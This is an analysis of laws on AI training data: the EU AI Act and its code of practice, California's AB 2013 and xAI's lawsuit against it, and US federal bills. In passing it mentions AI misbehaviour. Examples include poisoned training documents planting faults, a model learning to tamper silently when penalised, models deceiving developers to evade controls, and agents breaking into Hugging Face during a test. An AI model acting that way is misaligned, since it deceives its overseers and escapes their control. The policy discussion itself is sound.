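Article 10 is harder to apply when a supplier builds the loan tool on another company's general model. The supplier can check the loan files it used for fine-tuning, but it usually cannot see the web pages used to pretrain the model. Read literally, the article might cover both, though in practice the supplier would have to rely on what the model's developer told it about the pretraining data.

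### What developers of general models must document

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

The technical documentation must include the type and origin of the data and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", according to Prighter's *Annex XI*. Regulators, but not the public, receive the documentation on request. A developer that had not filtered its data for malware could satisfy this particular duty by recording that fact.

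Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, object that regulators have to trust the developer's description, and check it only after someone reports a problem. An inspector given a dataset could hide test documents in it before the filter ran, but Article 53 does not provide for such a test.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, do not have to prepare the technical documentation at all unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption spares small research groups some paperwork, but it also covers the kind of release for which filtering has the strongest case. The biology-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion training tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations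 per parameter per token, each model took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a four-hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

The EU restricts what developers collect for general models mainly through copyright. Developers need a policy for respecting authors who have reserved their rights against text and data mining. Signatories to the code's copyright chapter (European Commission, 2025) also promise not to bypass technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. A newspaper can therefore have its articles left out of a crawl. A virologist who thought her published methods were too dangerous for a model could use the same opt-out if she held the copyright, but she could not exclude anyone else's methods.

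### The public summary

The European Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says the template is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. More than 430 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation that preceded it.

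In the template, the developer identifies its main types of source, including public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A developer would tick the same box for 2 billion tokens as for 9 trillion.

For crawled data, a large developer lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from each. If it crawled 10 million domains, it would name 1 million. The programming forum with the malware might be among the 9 million left out, because a small site can still contain working attacks. If the forum were listed, a reader would know that the developer had collected something from it, but not whether a filter had later removed the malware.

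Developers also use the template to describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. A reader could learn from this whether a company had screened for child abuse images, but would learn much less about how it handled dangerous biology, since virology papers are usually legal.

Readers can learn little about Anthropic's web crawling from its summary for Claude Opus 5, except that the crawl was broad. The summary would not let a novelist check whether Anthropic had used her book, or a safety researcher check whether stories about hostile AI remained in the training data.

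Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. The EU's summary is a description. A modest form of access would be a search tool that tells people, yes or no, whether the developer trained on a document they submit. This would help the novelist without requiring the developer to publish the dataset, although quotations and near-copies would make some answers uncertain.

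### What the code requires for the most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes how to meet these duties. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote it.

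Signing the code of practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

CSET says that companies that sign the code of practice are presumed to comply with the Act, which seems too strong. Under the code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 53 grants a presumption of compliance only for following harmonised European standards.

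The code contains real commitments, but several of its references to data and reasoning are examples that a signatory may ignore.

| Subject | What a signatory must do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Consider it among possible safety measures | Example |
| Checking training data for tampering | Check, or reduce the risk of sabotage in another way | Duty with an alternative |
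| Giving outside evaluators the chain of thought | Provide it if it exists, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one | Duty with an exception |
| Reporting that reasoning has become less legible | Report information that regulators need about material changes in risk | Example of what the duty covers |
| Keeping reasoning readable | Nothing specific | No duty |
| Giving evaluators the model's activations | Provide access "as appropriate" | Conditional duty |
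| Using interpretability methods | Nothing specific | No duty |

The check for tampering is the chapter's closest equivalent to a firm rule on training data. It is listed among the measures against insider threats, but a developer could also use it to look for poisoned documents. The code does not set a detection rate, however, and 250 missed malicious documents might be enough to plant a fault in a model. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose parameters are already public.

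### When filtering might become compulsory in practice

The code's list of possible safety measures begins with filtering training data. The only target it mentions for filtering is data that might lead to bad tendencies, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". This is an odd example, because dispositions are hard to filter out and nobody has identified a set of web pages whose removal makes a model's reasoning faithful.

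A signatory to the code must choose measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including hostile retraining, and must take account of how it will release the model. For an open-weight model, these requirements rule out output filters and trained refusals, which users can easily remove. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering the training data held up much longer, for up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining.

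A developer might want to publish the parameters of a model whose knowledge of virology would otherwise create an unacceptable risk. The Commission could reasonably argue that the developer had to filter the training data, find a safeguard that survived retraining equally well, or keep the parameters private. This argument is an inference from the general duty, and the developer could reply that withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining does not make filtering robust either. If so, the code would support keeping the parameters private.

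The code leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models. It requires a safety margin but gives no figure comparable to China's limit of 5 per cent bad material in a source. The lack of a fixed figure makes the rule easier to adapt to new evidence but harder for outsiders to test.

### Reasoning traces and access to the model

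The code is more useful on written reasoning. Davies and Bearman wanted qualified outsiders to have access to raw chains of thought, and signatories must give this access, free of charge, to an adequate number of independent evaluators after a model's release. If a version of the model with fewer safeguards exists, signatories must also give evaluators access to that version and, if available, its chain of thought. The duty does not apply if the developer can show that the model is no riskier than one that has already passed its assessment.

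The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time to evaluate a model for most risks before release. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. This gives regulators a reason to ask why the test was so short, but it does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and a developer can use several evaluators.

Astra's decline in monitorability would also belong in the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office. The code lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of relevant information, because it may weaken a safeguard. The report must also describe the limits of the developer's safety measures. One example in the code is training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify. If a developer penalised a model for writing about tampering and the model learned to tamper silently, the developer would have to report that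 limitation once it knew of it.

These provisions resemble the duty to measure and report in the first half of the third draft clause on written reasoning. The code has no equivalent of the second half, which would prohibit training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The public may also learn little, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

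The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. The code lists a lack of explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk, and provides for access to activations "where appropriate". That qualification matters because most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues note. An evaluator who gets only the chain of thought can test its faithfulness, but cannot suppress an internal feature to see whether the answer changes. Developers can object that wider access makes theft more likely, and the code directs them to weigh that risk.

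### What a refused applicant can ask

When a bank uses a high-risk AI system to assess loan applications, the Act divides the duty to explain between the supplier and the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". If the system gives an applicant a score of 640, the bank needs to know what that score means and how reliable it is.

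The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the applicant's own right to an explanation. She can demand one from the bank if it bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights.

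Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so its value depends partly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

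Legal scholars have disagreed about whether the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sceptics point out that it mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding on its own. Supporters rely on articles that entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and argue that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

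The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the supporters in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court also suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

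A bank can produce that kind of explanation without interpretability. If the bank raises the applicant's income on the form from €30,000 to €36,000 and the system then approves the loan, the bank can tell her that income made the difference. Changing one fact at a time can miss cases where two facts matter only in combination. The test is still better evidence than the model's own written explanation, which may not reflect how it reached the decision.

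Article 86 adds most to the GDPR when a person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer considers the score and then refuses the applicant, the bank may argue that the decision was not "solely" automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. In 2023 the Court of Justice limited this argument by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 avoids much of the dispute because it covers any qualifying decision based on a high-risk system's output. But AlgoSoc expects the new right to have limited practical effect, since it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR.

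### Enforcement and postponement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, evaluate models and order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

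These powers partly answer Kyrychenko and colleagues' objection about trust. The Commission can request technical documentation and additional information it needs to assess compliance. If a developer claimed to have filtered out dangerous virology, the Commission could request the filter's error rates and a sample of the documents that passed the filter. It would need technical staff to choose and read the sample, and it could enforce only the Act's duties. A developer that honestly documented poor filtering might comply with Article 53 but still have to answer for the resulting risk if its model was among the most capable.

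Just before the new powers began, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main requirements, including Articles 10 and 13, will now apply to uses such as credit scoring and hiring from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. In its proposal, the European Commission justified the change by saying that implementation problems could prevent key provisions from taking effect properly.

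Article 86 is in a different chapter from these requirements, so an applicant may be able to invoke it sooner, but the delay still weakens it in practice. Until December 2027 the supplier of a loan tool does not have to give the bank the information required by Article 13, so the bank may have little to tell the applicant. For now, the applicant's better claim is usually under the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to that law as well, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that Parliament and the member states are still negotiating them.

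## California's training-data law and the lawsuit against it

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers to publish a description of their training data. Three days before the requirement began, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the law as unconstitutional. The case matters for curation laws too, because a court that stopped a state from requiring a description of training data would be unlikely to let it make developers remove some of that data.

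### Twelve topics and no filter

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post documentation on their websites before Californians can use a new system, and again before any update that materially changes how it works. Fine-tuning can count as such an update, so a small firm that turned an open-weight model into a public legal-advice chatbot might also have to publish a summary.

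The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

The "high-level summary" must address at least 12 topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the types of data points and their number, which can be a range. They must say when they collected the data, when they first used it, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also disclose whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they used synthetic data.

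Only one item concerns curation. The developer must disclose whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer that had trained on the forum with working malware could leave the malware in and still comply by reporting that it removed duplicates to improve performance, or that it did no cleaning at all. The statute sets no standard for filters and does not require developers to report how many harmful documents a filter missed.

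AB 2013 defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validation, so it would cover the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned. The developer might accurately describe them as programming exercises, which would not warn readers of the risk. It is less clear whether the law covers reinforcement learning. The statute does not name it, and a model's own attempts at a task do not clearly fit the definition of synthetic data, which developers create from "seed data" and which shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics.

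The published statements, including xAI's, describe training data in broad categories. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings may find a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

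AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for that enforcement.

### The trade-secret claim

xAI published its statement on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It said the statement revealed no trade secrets but that full compliance would. The state argued that xAI had no standing to sue, and lost on that point. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI faced a credible risk of enforcement, because it wanted to disclose nothing further and the state would not promise to leave it alone.

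In January xAI asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the company's dataset information was private property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The company argued that a trade secret is valuable because others do not know it, so forced publication would destroy it just as seizure would. It added that it had begun investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, and could not have expected to lose its secrets.

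The judge found xAI's claim too general. xAI conceded in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap, and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so a developer with more specific evidence might succeed where xAI failed.

This claim would be more serious against a detailed curation law. xAI argued that disclosing anything beyond whether it had cleaned its data would expose its methods. A law that made developers publish their filters' rules and error rates would demand much more. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having developers give the details to a regulator in confidence, as the EU does with technical documentation.

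### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. When a law compels companies to publish information, American courts may apply a stricter or more lenient test, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely | xAI |
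| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California, on appeal |

xAI gave two reasons for the strictest test. AB 2013 makes it publish particular content, and in the company's view the law also discriminates by viewpoint. It exempts favoured purposes such as aviation, and legislators wanted to expose biased data, which xAI called an indirect attempt to influence what its models say.

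The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's answer at length. A phrase xAI relied on, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a trade-union federation, not from a legislator or the statute. xAI had also quoted a Senate committee analysis that listed identifying and mitigating bias among the bill's purposes, so its argument about motive did not rest only on the federation's words. But LawAI notes in its legal commentary that the statute requires no reporting on bias, and it also finds the argument from the exemptions weak.

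Judge Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For example, a buyer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected the suggestion that no consumer could use the information, but thought evidence might still show that high-level summaries have little value or that the law requires more than necessary.

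xAI also called the law vague. It said it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages, and that the statute never defines "dataset". The judge observed that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint, and found the list of topics probably clear enough.

On 4 March 2026 the judge refused the injunction, which required xAI to show that it was likely to win. California's victory was narrower than it looked, because he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim.

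### The appeal

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief. The company argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, and that the judge had speculated about what the state might prove later. This is a fair criticism if intermediate scrutiny applies, because under that test the state has to justify the law.

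Outside groups filed briefs supporting California in July. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a similar brief, which argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about products.

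The comparison with food labels supports California's legal argument, since both kinds of disclosure state facts about a product. But it makes the summaries that companies have published seem more informative than they are. A cereal packet lists specific ingredients such as oats, sugar and salt, whereas "public internet data" names only a broad category. A laboratory can also measure the sugar in cereal without the manufacturer's help.

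Three appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, AB 2013 remains in force and Judge Bernal has paused proceedings in his court. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could return to him whichever side wins.

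The level of scrutiny the Ninth Circuit applies may matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue, so a state could spend years defending a law that is eventually upheld.

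### Would a duty to remove data fare worse?

Judge Bernal upheld AB 2013 for now, partly because he found that it contained no "plan to regulate or censor models" based on their training data. A law requiring curated training data would be such a plan, so California could no longer argue that it was only informing customers, or rely on *Zauderer*, a test for compelled disclosures.

Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, raised the speech objection to removal at a panel in a congressional office building on 22 September 2026 (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026). He said that developers make expressive choices when they select a model's data and train it by reinforcement learning, but he put more weight on the rights of users. He argued that Americans have a right to receive information from a chatbot, just as they have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First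 Amendment rights himself. He also argued that a state could not avoid the problem by regulating the inputs, just as it could not tax a newspaper's ink and paper to control the news.

Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed that officials might try to control which viewpoints people encounter. But she said that many of the things developers do to create chatbots are not expressive, and that it is hard to tell which are. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology largely agreed with Barthold on users' rights, and added that the First Amendment has never been absolute.

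Iorio's distinction fits what developers report. Reflection chooses its data mixtures for training efficiency, which looks more like engineering than editing. Anthropic's decision to train Claude on documents about its principles and stories of well-behaved AI is much closer to an author's choice. A court might protect choices like Anthropic's but not choices like Reflection's. Barthold's argument about users would apply to both, because users lose the same information whatever the developer's reason for including it.

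The strength of the objection would depend on which subject the law removed from training data. Child sexual abuse images have no constitutional protection, so a duty to screen for them should survive a challenge. Skladany's proposed ban on behavioural economics would be very hard to defend, because it would remove a large body of lawful research for the ideas in it, and no experiment has shown that removing it prevents manipulation.

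Dangerous biology falls between the two. A state has a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but under strict scrutiny it would also have to show that the required filtering removed little else and that milder measures would not work. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter would be easier to justify than their blocklist alone, which deleted far more harmless text. The state would also have a stronger case for open-weight models, because output filters are not an alternative there. These are predictions, since xAI's suit challenges only a duty to describe training data.

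### Three ways a disclosure law can fail

AB 2013 may achieve little even if it survives in court. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in data-transparency policy, which they describe as gaps in specification, enforcement and impact, and AB 2013 has all three to some degree.

The specification gap is the difference between what lawmakers hope a disclosure will achieve and what they require companies to disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. For a model trained on the web, the answer is almost always yes. That answer doesn't tell a woman whether the model learned from a forum post about her illness. She would need a way to search the data, which AB 2013 doesn't provide.

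The same gap weakens an example that supporters of the law often use, the child abuse images that researchers found in the LAION-5B dataset. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who helped file one of the briefs for California, cite this example in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* and acknowledge that the discovery was possible because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A high-level summary would not have mentioned the images. At best it would have named the dataset, which researchers could then have inspected only because it was public.

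AB 2013 is hard to enforce because the state has no means to check that a disclosure is true. The law creates no inspection procedure, and the state cannot test a summary by questioning the chatbot, because a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it. Complaints may have to come from insiders, such as data workers or vendors who know that a statement is wrong. If a company falsely claimed to have removed personal information, California would probably need the company's internal records to prove it.

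The third gap is in impact, because even an accurate disclosure may not change what developers do. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful, and a warning that "transparency-washing" can give the illusion of reform. xAI similarly says that consumers judge a model by its performance. It sees this weakness as a reason to strike the law down, while Shen and colleagues want either fuller disclosure or technical methods of checking claims without revealing the data.

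The summaries could also be useful to people other than consumers. A hospital choosing between two models could ask why one supplier reports licensed medical data and the other does not. Journalists and lawyers can use a summary as a lead. These benefits are plausible, but the law has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has yet shown that it changed what a developer put into a model.

### AB 412 and information that may not exist

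A more demanding bill, AB 412, would narrow the specification gap for copyright by making developers identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. Legislators were still considering it in June 2026, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called compliance practically impossible. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) republishes the EFF's argument.

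The EFF objects that developers cannot compile the list. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable catalogue of protected works to compare a dataset with, so even unlimited computing power would not make the comparison possible. A software company can register its code without showing the code to the public. Someone may post a poem on a forum with no sign of who wrote it or whether the author registered it.

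The EFF also fears that the bill would entrench large companies, which can afford compliance teams. Recent amendments exempt universities and government bodies, but not a hobbyist who adapts a model and puts it online.

Supporters reply that creative workers need some leverage against large technology companies. A list would be valuable to a novelist for that reason, but the developer would still need a way to produce it. The EFF answers that rights holders are already suing AI companies without difficulty. This slightly understates the problem, because a novelist has to suspect that a company used her book before she can sue.

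The bill could achieve its aim without a complete list. In the yes-or-no search that Shen and colleagues describe, the novelist, who is best able to identify her work, would do so by supplying its text and registration number. A small developer would still need affordable search tools.

AB 2013 avoids the difficulty by requiring developers to disclose only whether the data includes protected material, so a developer that crawled the web can say yes without identifying individual works.

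### What state legislators have done with these ideas

The advice California's legislators received also favoured disclosure. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics after vetoing a broader safety bill, found that companies disclose too little about several subjects, including how they source training data. It recommended more transparency, outside assessment and whistleblower protection, but not a filtering standard or a duty to trace a model's computation.

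SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows that approach. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might discover such deception by reading chains of thought or examining activations, but SB 53 does not require developers to do either, or to filter pretraining data.

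A package of bills was promised at an Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October 2026. The bills could require each developer to state in its framework whether it filtered its pretraining data for dangerous biology, and with what error rates. This would tell the public far more about safety than AB 2013's item on data cleaning. It would still only require developers to describe what they did, so it would face the weaker of the two constitutional objections.

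At hearings in Illinois in April 2026, industry opponents argued that separate state laws would create a "patchwork" of rules. This argument is fairly weak against disclosure laws. Most of the work is in finding the facts, which a company does once and can then use to write one summary for California and another for the EU.

The patchwork argument is much stronger against laws that require developers to remove training data. A developer normally pretrains one model for the whole country, and a separate run for each state would cost far too much. If California required developers to delete virology papers and Illinois did not, people in Illinois would probably get the California model. One state's legislature would then have decided what chatbots across the country could learn, without the agreement of voters in other states. Developers might one day be able to offer each state its own version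 by removing groups of neurons from a single model, but for now filtering requirements make more sense at the national level than the state level.

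## Bills and inquiries in the US Congress and the UK Parliament

A single national rule on filtering training data would spare developers from conflicting state rules, but Congress has not come close to writing one. The main federal proposals would require developers to publish documents, submit to audits and report incidents, but none would require them to filter training data for safety or trace a model's computation. In the UK, a House of Commons committee called in November 2026 for strong powers over the training of AI systems, but its list of gaps in British law does not include the lack of a filtering or tracing requirement.

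### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) is the nearest federal equivalent of California's AB 2013. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 26 March 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Sara Jacobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later. Developers might therefore have no new duties until about 15 months after the bill became law.

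The bill covers any company that offers a foundation model meeting one of four tests:

- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- it performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or consumers

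The computing test would miss some capable models. Beam uses about 23.4 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, such a model would cross the threshold only after training on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 23.4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.1 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 710 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The other tests could still cover the model if it became popular or dangerous. But the bill doesn't specify a benchmark for dangerous performance, so a company with a new, little-used model would have to guess whether it was covered. The FTC would have to give the company at least 14 days' notice before taking enforcement action.

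Beyer had introduced an earlier version with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, in December 2023, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The new text still lets the FTC adjust a threshold for "monthly output instances", although none of the four tests mentions one. The provision may be left over from an earlier draft. The House referred H.R. 8094 to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. It will also lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

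### What the public would learn about the "black box"

The FTC's rules would have to cover eight kinds of information, three of which concern data. Developers would have to summarise their data sources and collection methods, including whether they keep what users type. They would also have to describe their "data governance procedures" and, in broad terms, the size and composition of the training data. As under AB 2013, a developer could do all this and still leave working malware in the data, because the bill sets no standard for what the procedures must achieve.

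Beyer presents the bill as a response to the opacity of foundation models. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), he says that these models, "commonly described as a 'black box'", do not give consumers the tools to understand why a model responds as it does. He cites rejected loan and housing applications as harms that make the reform important.

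The bill would require developers to report how their models perform on standard benchmarks and what precautions the models have for questions in 12 sensitive fields, including loans, hiring and biological weapons. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring an explanation of individual decisions, but a rejected applicant would still not learn which fact on her form had counted against her.

The bill would give the public only a summary of the data behind foundation models. Its opening line mentions algorithms, but none of its eight items covers how a model reaches an output. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* therefore overstates the bill when it says the data and algorithms would be made public.

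Beyer also makes a more modest claim, that background information would help people decide whether to trust a model for a given task. This is plausible. For example, a hospital in Miami might learn that a model was trained on very little Spanish, and test it more carefully before using it with Spanish-speaking patients.

The FTC could also ask for more than the minimum. The bill would direct it to improve transparency about the "operations" of models and to require results on public or industry-standard benchmarks. If researchers agreed on a standard test of chain-of-thought monitorability, the FTC could probably make developers publish their scores. Whether it did so would depend largely on who ran the agency.

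### Trade secrets and open models

Companies could redact what they publish to protect security or public safety, or to comply with another federal law, as long as they identified and briefly justified each redaction. The bill does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction, so a company in xAI's position might repeat xAI's claim that forced publication takes its property. The FTC could reduce that risk by collecting the sensitive details privately, which the bill allows.

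The bill exempts any "fully open-source" model but does not define the phrase. Olmo 3 should qualify, since its data, code and parameters are all public. It is less clear whether a model would qualify if the company published only its parameters.

The exemption makes more sense if "fully" includes the data. If publishing the parameters were enough, the bill would exempt the kind of release for which the case for filtering is strongest. The test of 10 million monthly downloads would also apply to few models, since most downloaded models have public parameters.

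H.R. 8094 has no clause overriding state laws, so AB 2013 would remain in force beside it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, industry has asked for federal transparency rules so that companies can follow one set of requirements instead of several. This bill would not give them that, but a developer could reuse its work, since the bill allows the FTC to accept a system card that contains the required information.

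### Six other proposals

A second disclosure bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, appeared in the Senate on 24 September 2026. Its sponsors are the Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. The data a model collects may mean what users type into it, which would make the bill weaker than AB 2013 on training data. The bill covers open-source models.

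In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Officials could ask for the training data, code and parameters. In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a much broader discussion draft that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and declare that training on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use.

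In the summer of 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which concentrates on safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and H.R. 8094 applies only to companies that offer a model to others.

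Senators have also been negotiating a wider law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic proposes the system of compulsory outside testing that Amodei described in June.

| Proposal | Duties on data | Duties on reasoning | Status in early December 2026 |
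| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H.R. 8094 | Summarise sources, composition and governance | None; report benchmark results | Referred to committee in March |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Disclose the data that models collect | None reported; disclose safeguards | Introduced in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Hand over training data if officials ask | None; officials can ask for parameters | Introduced in 2025, not law |
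| Obernolte-Trahan, H.R. 9925 | None reported | None reported; audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Blackburn's draft | Get permission to train on copyrighted works | No duty to trace computation | Discussion draft, not law |
| Senate talks | None reported | None reported; duty of care | Under negotiation in September, not law |
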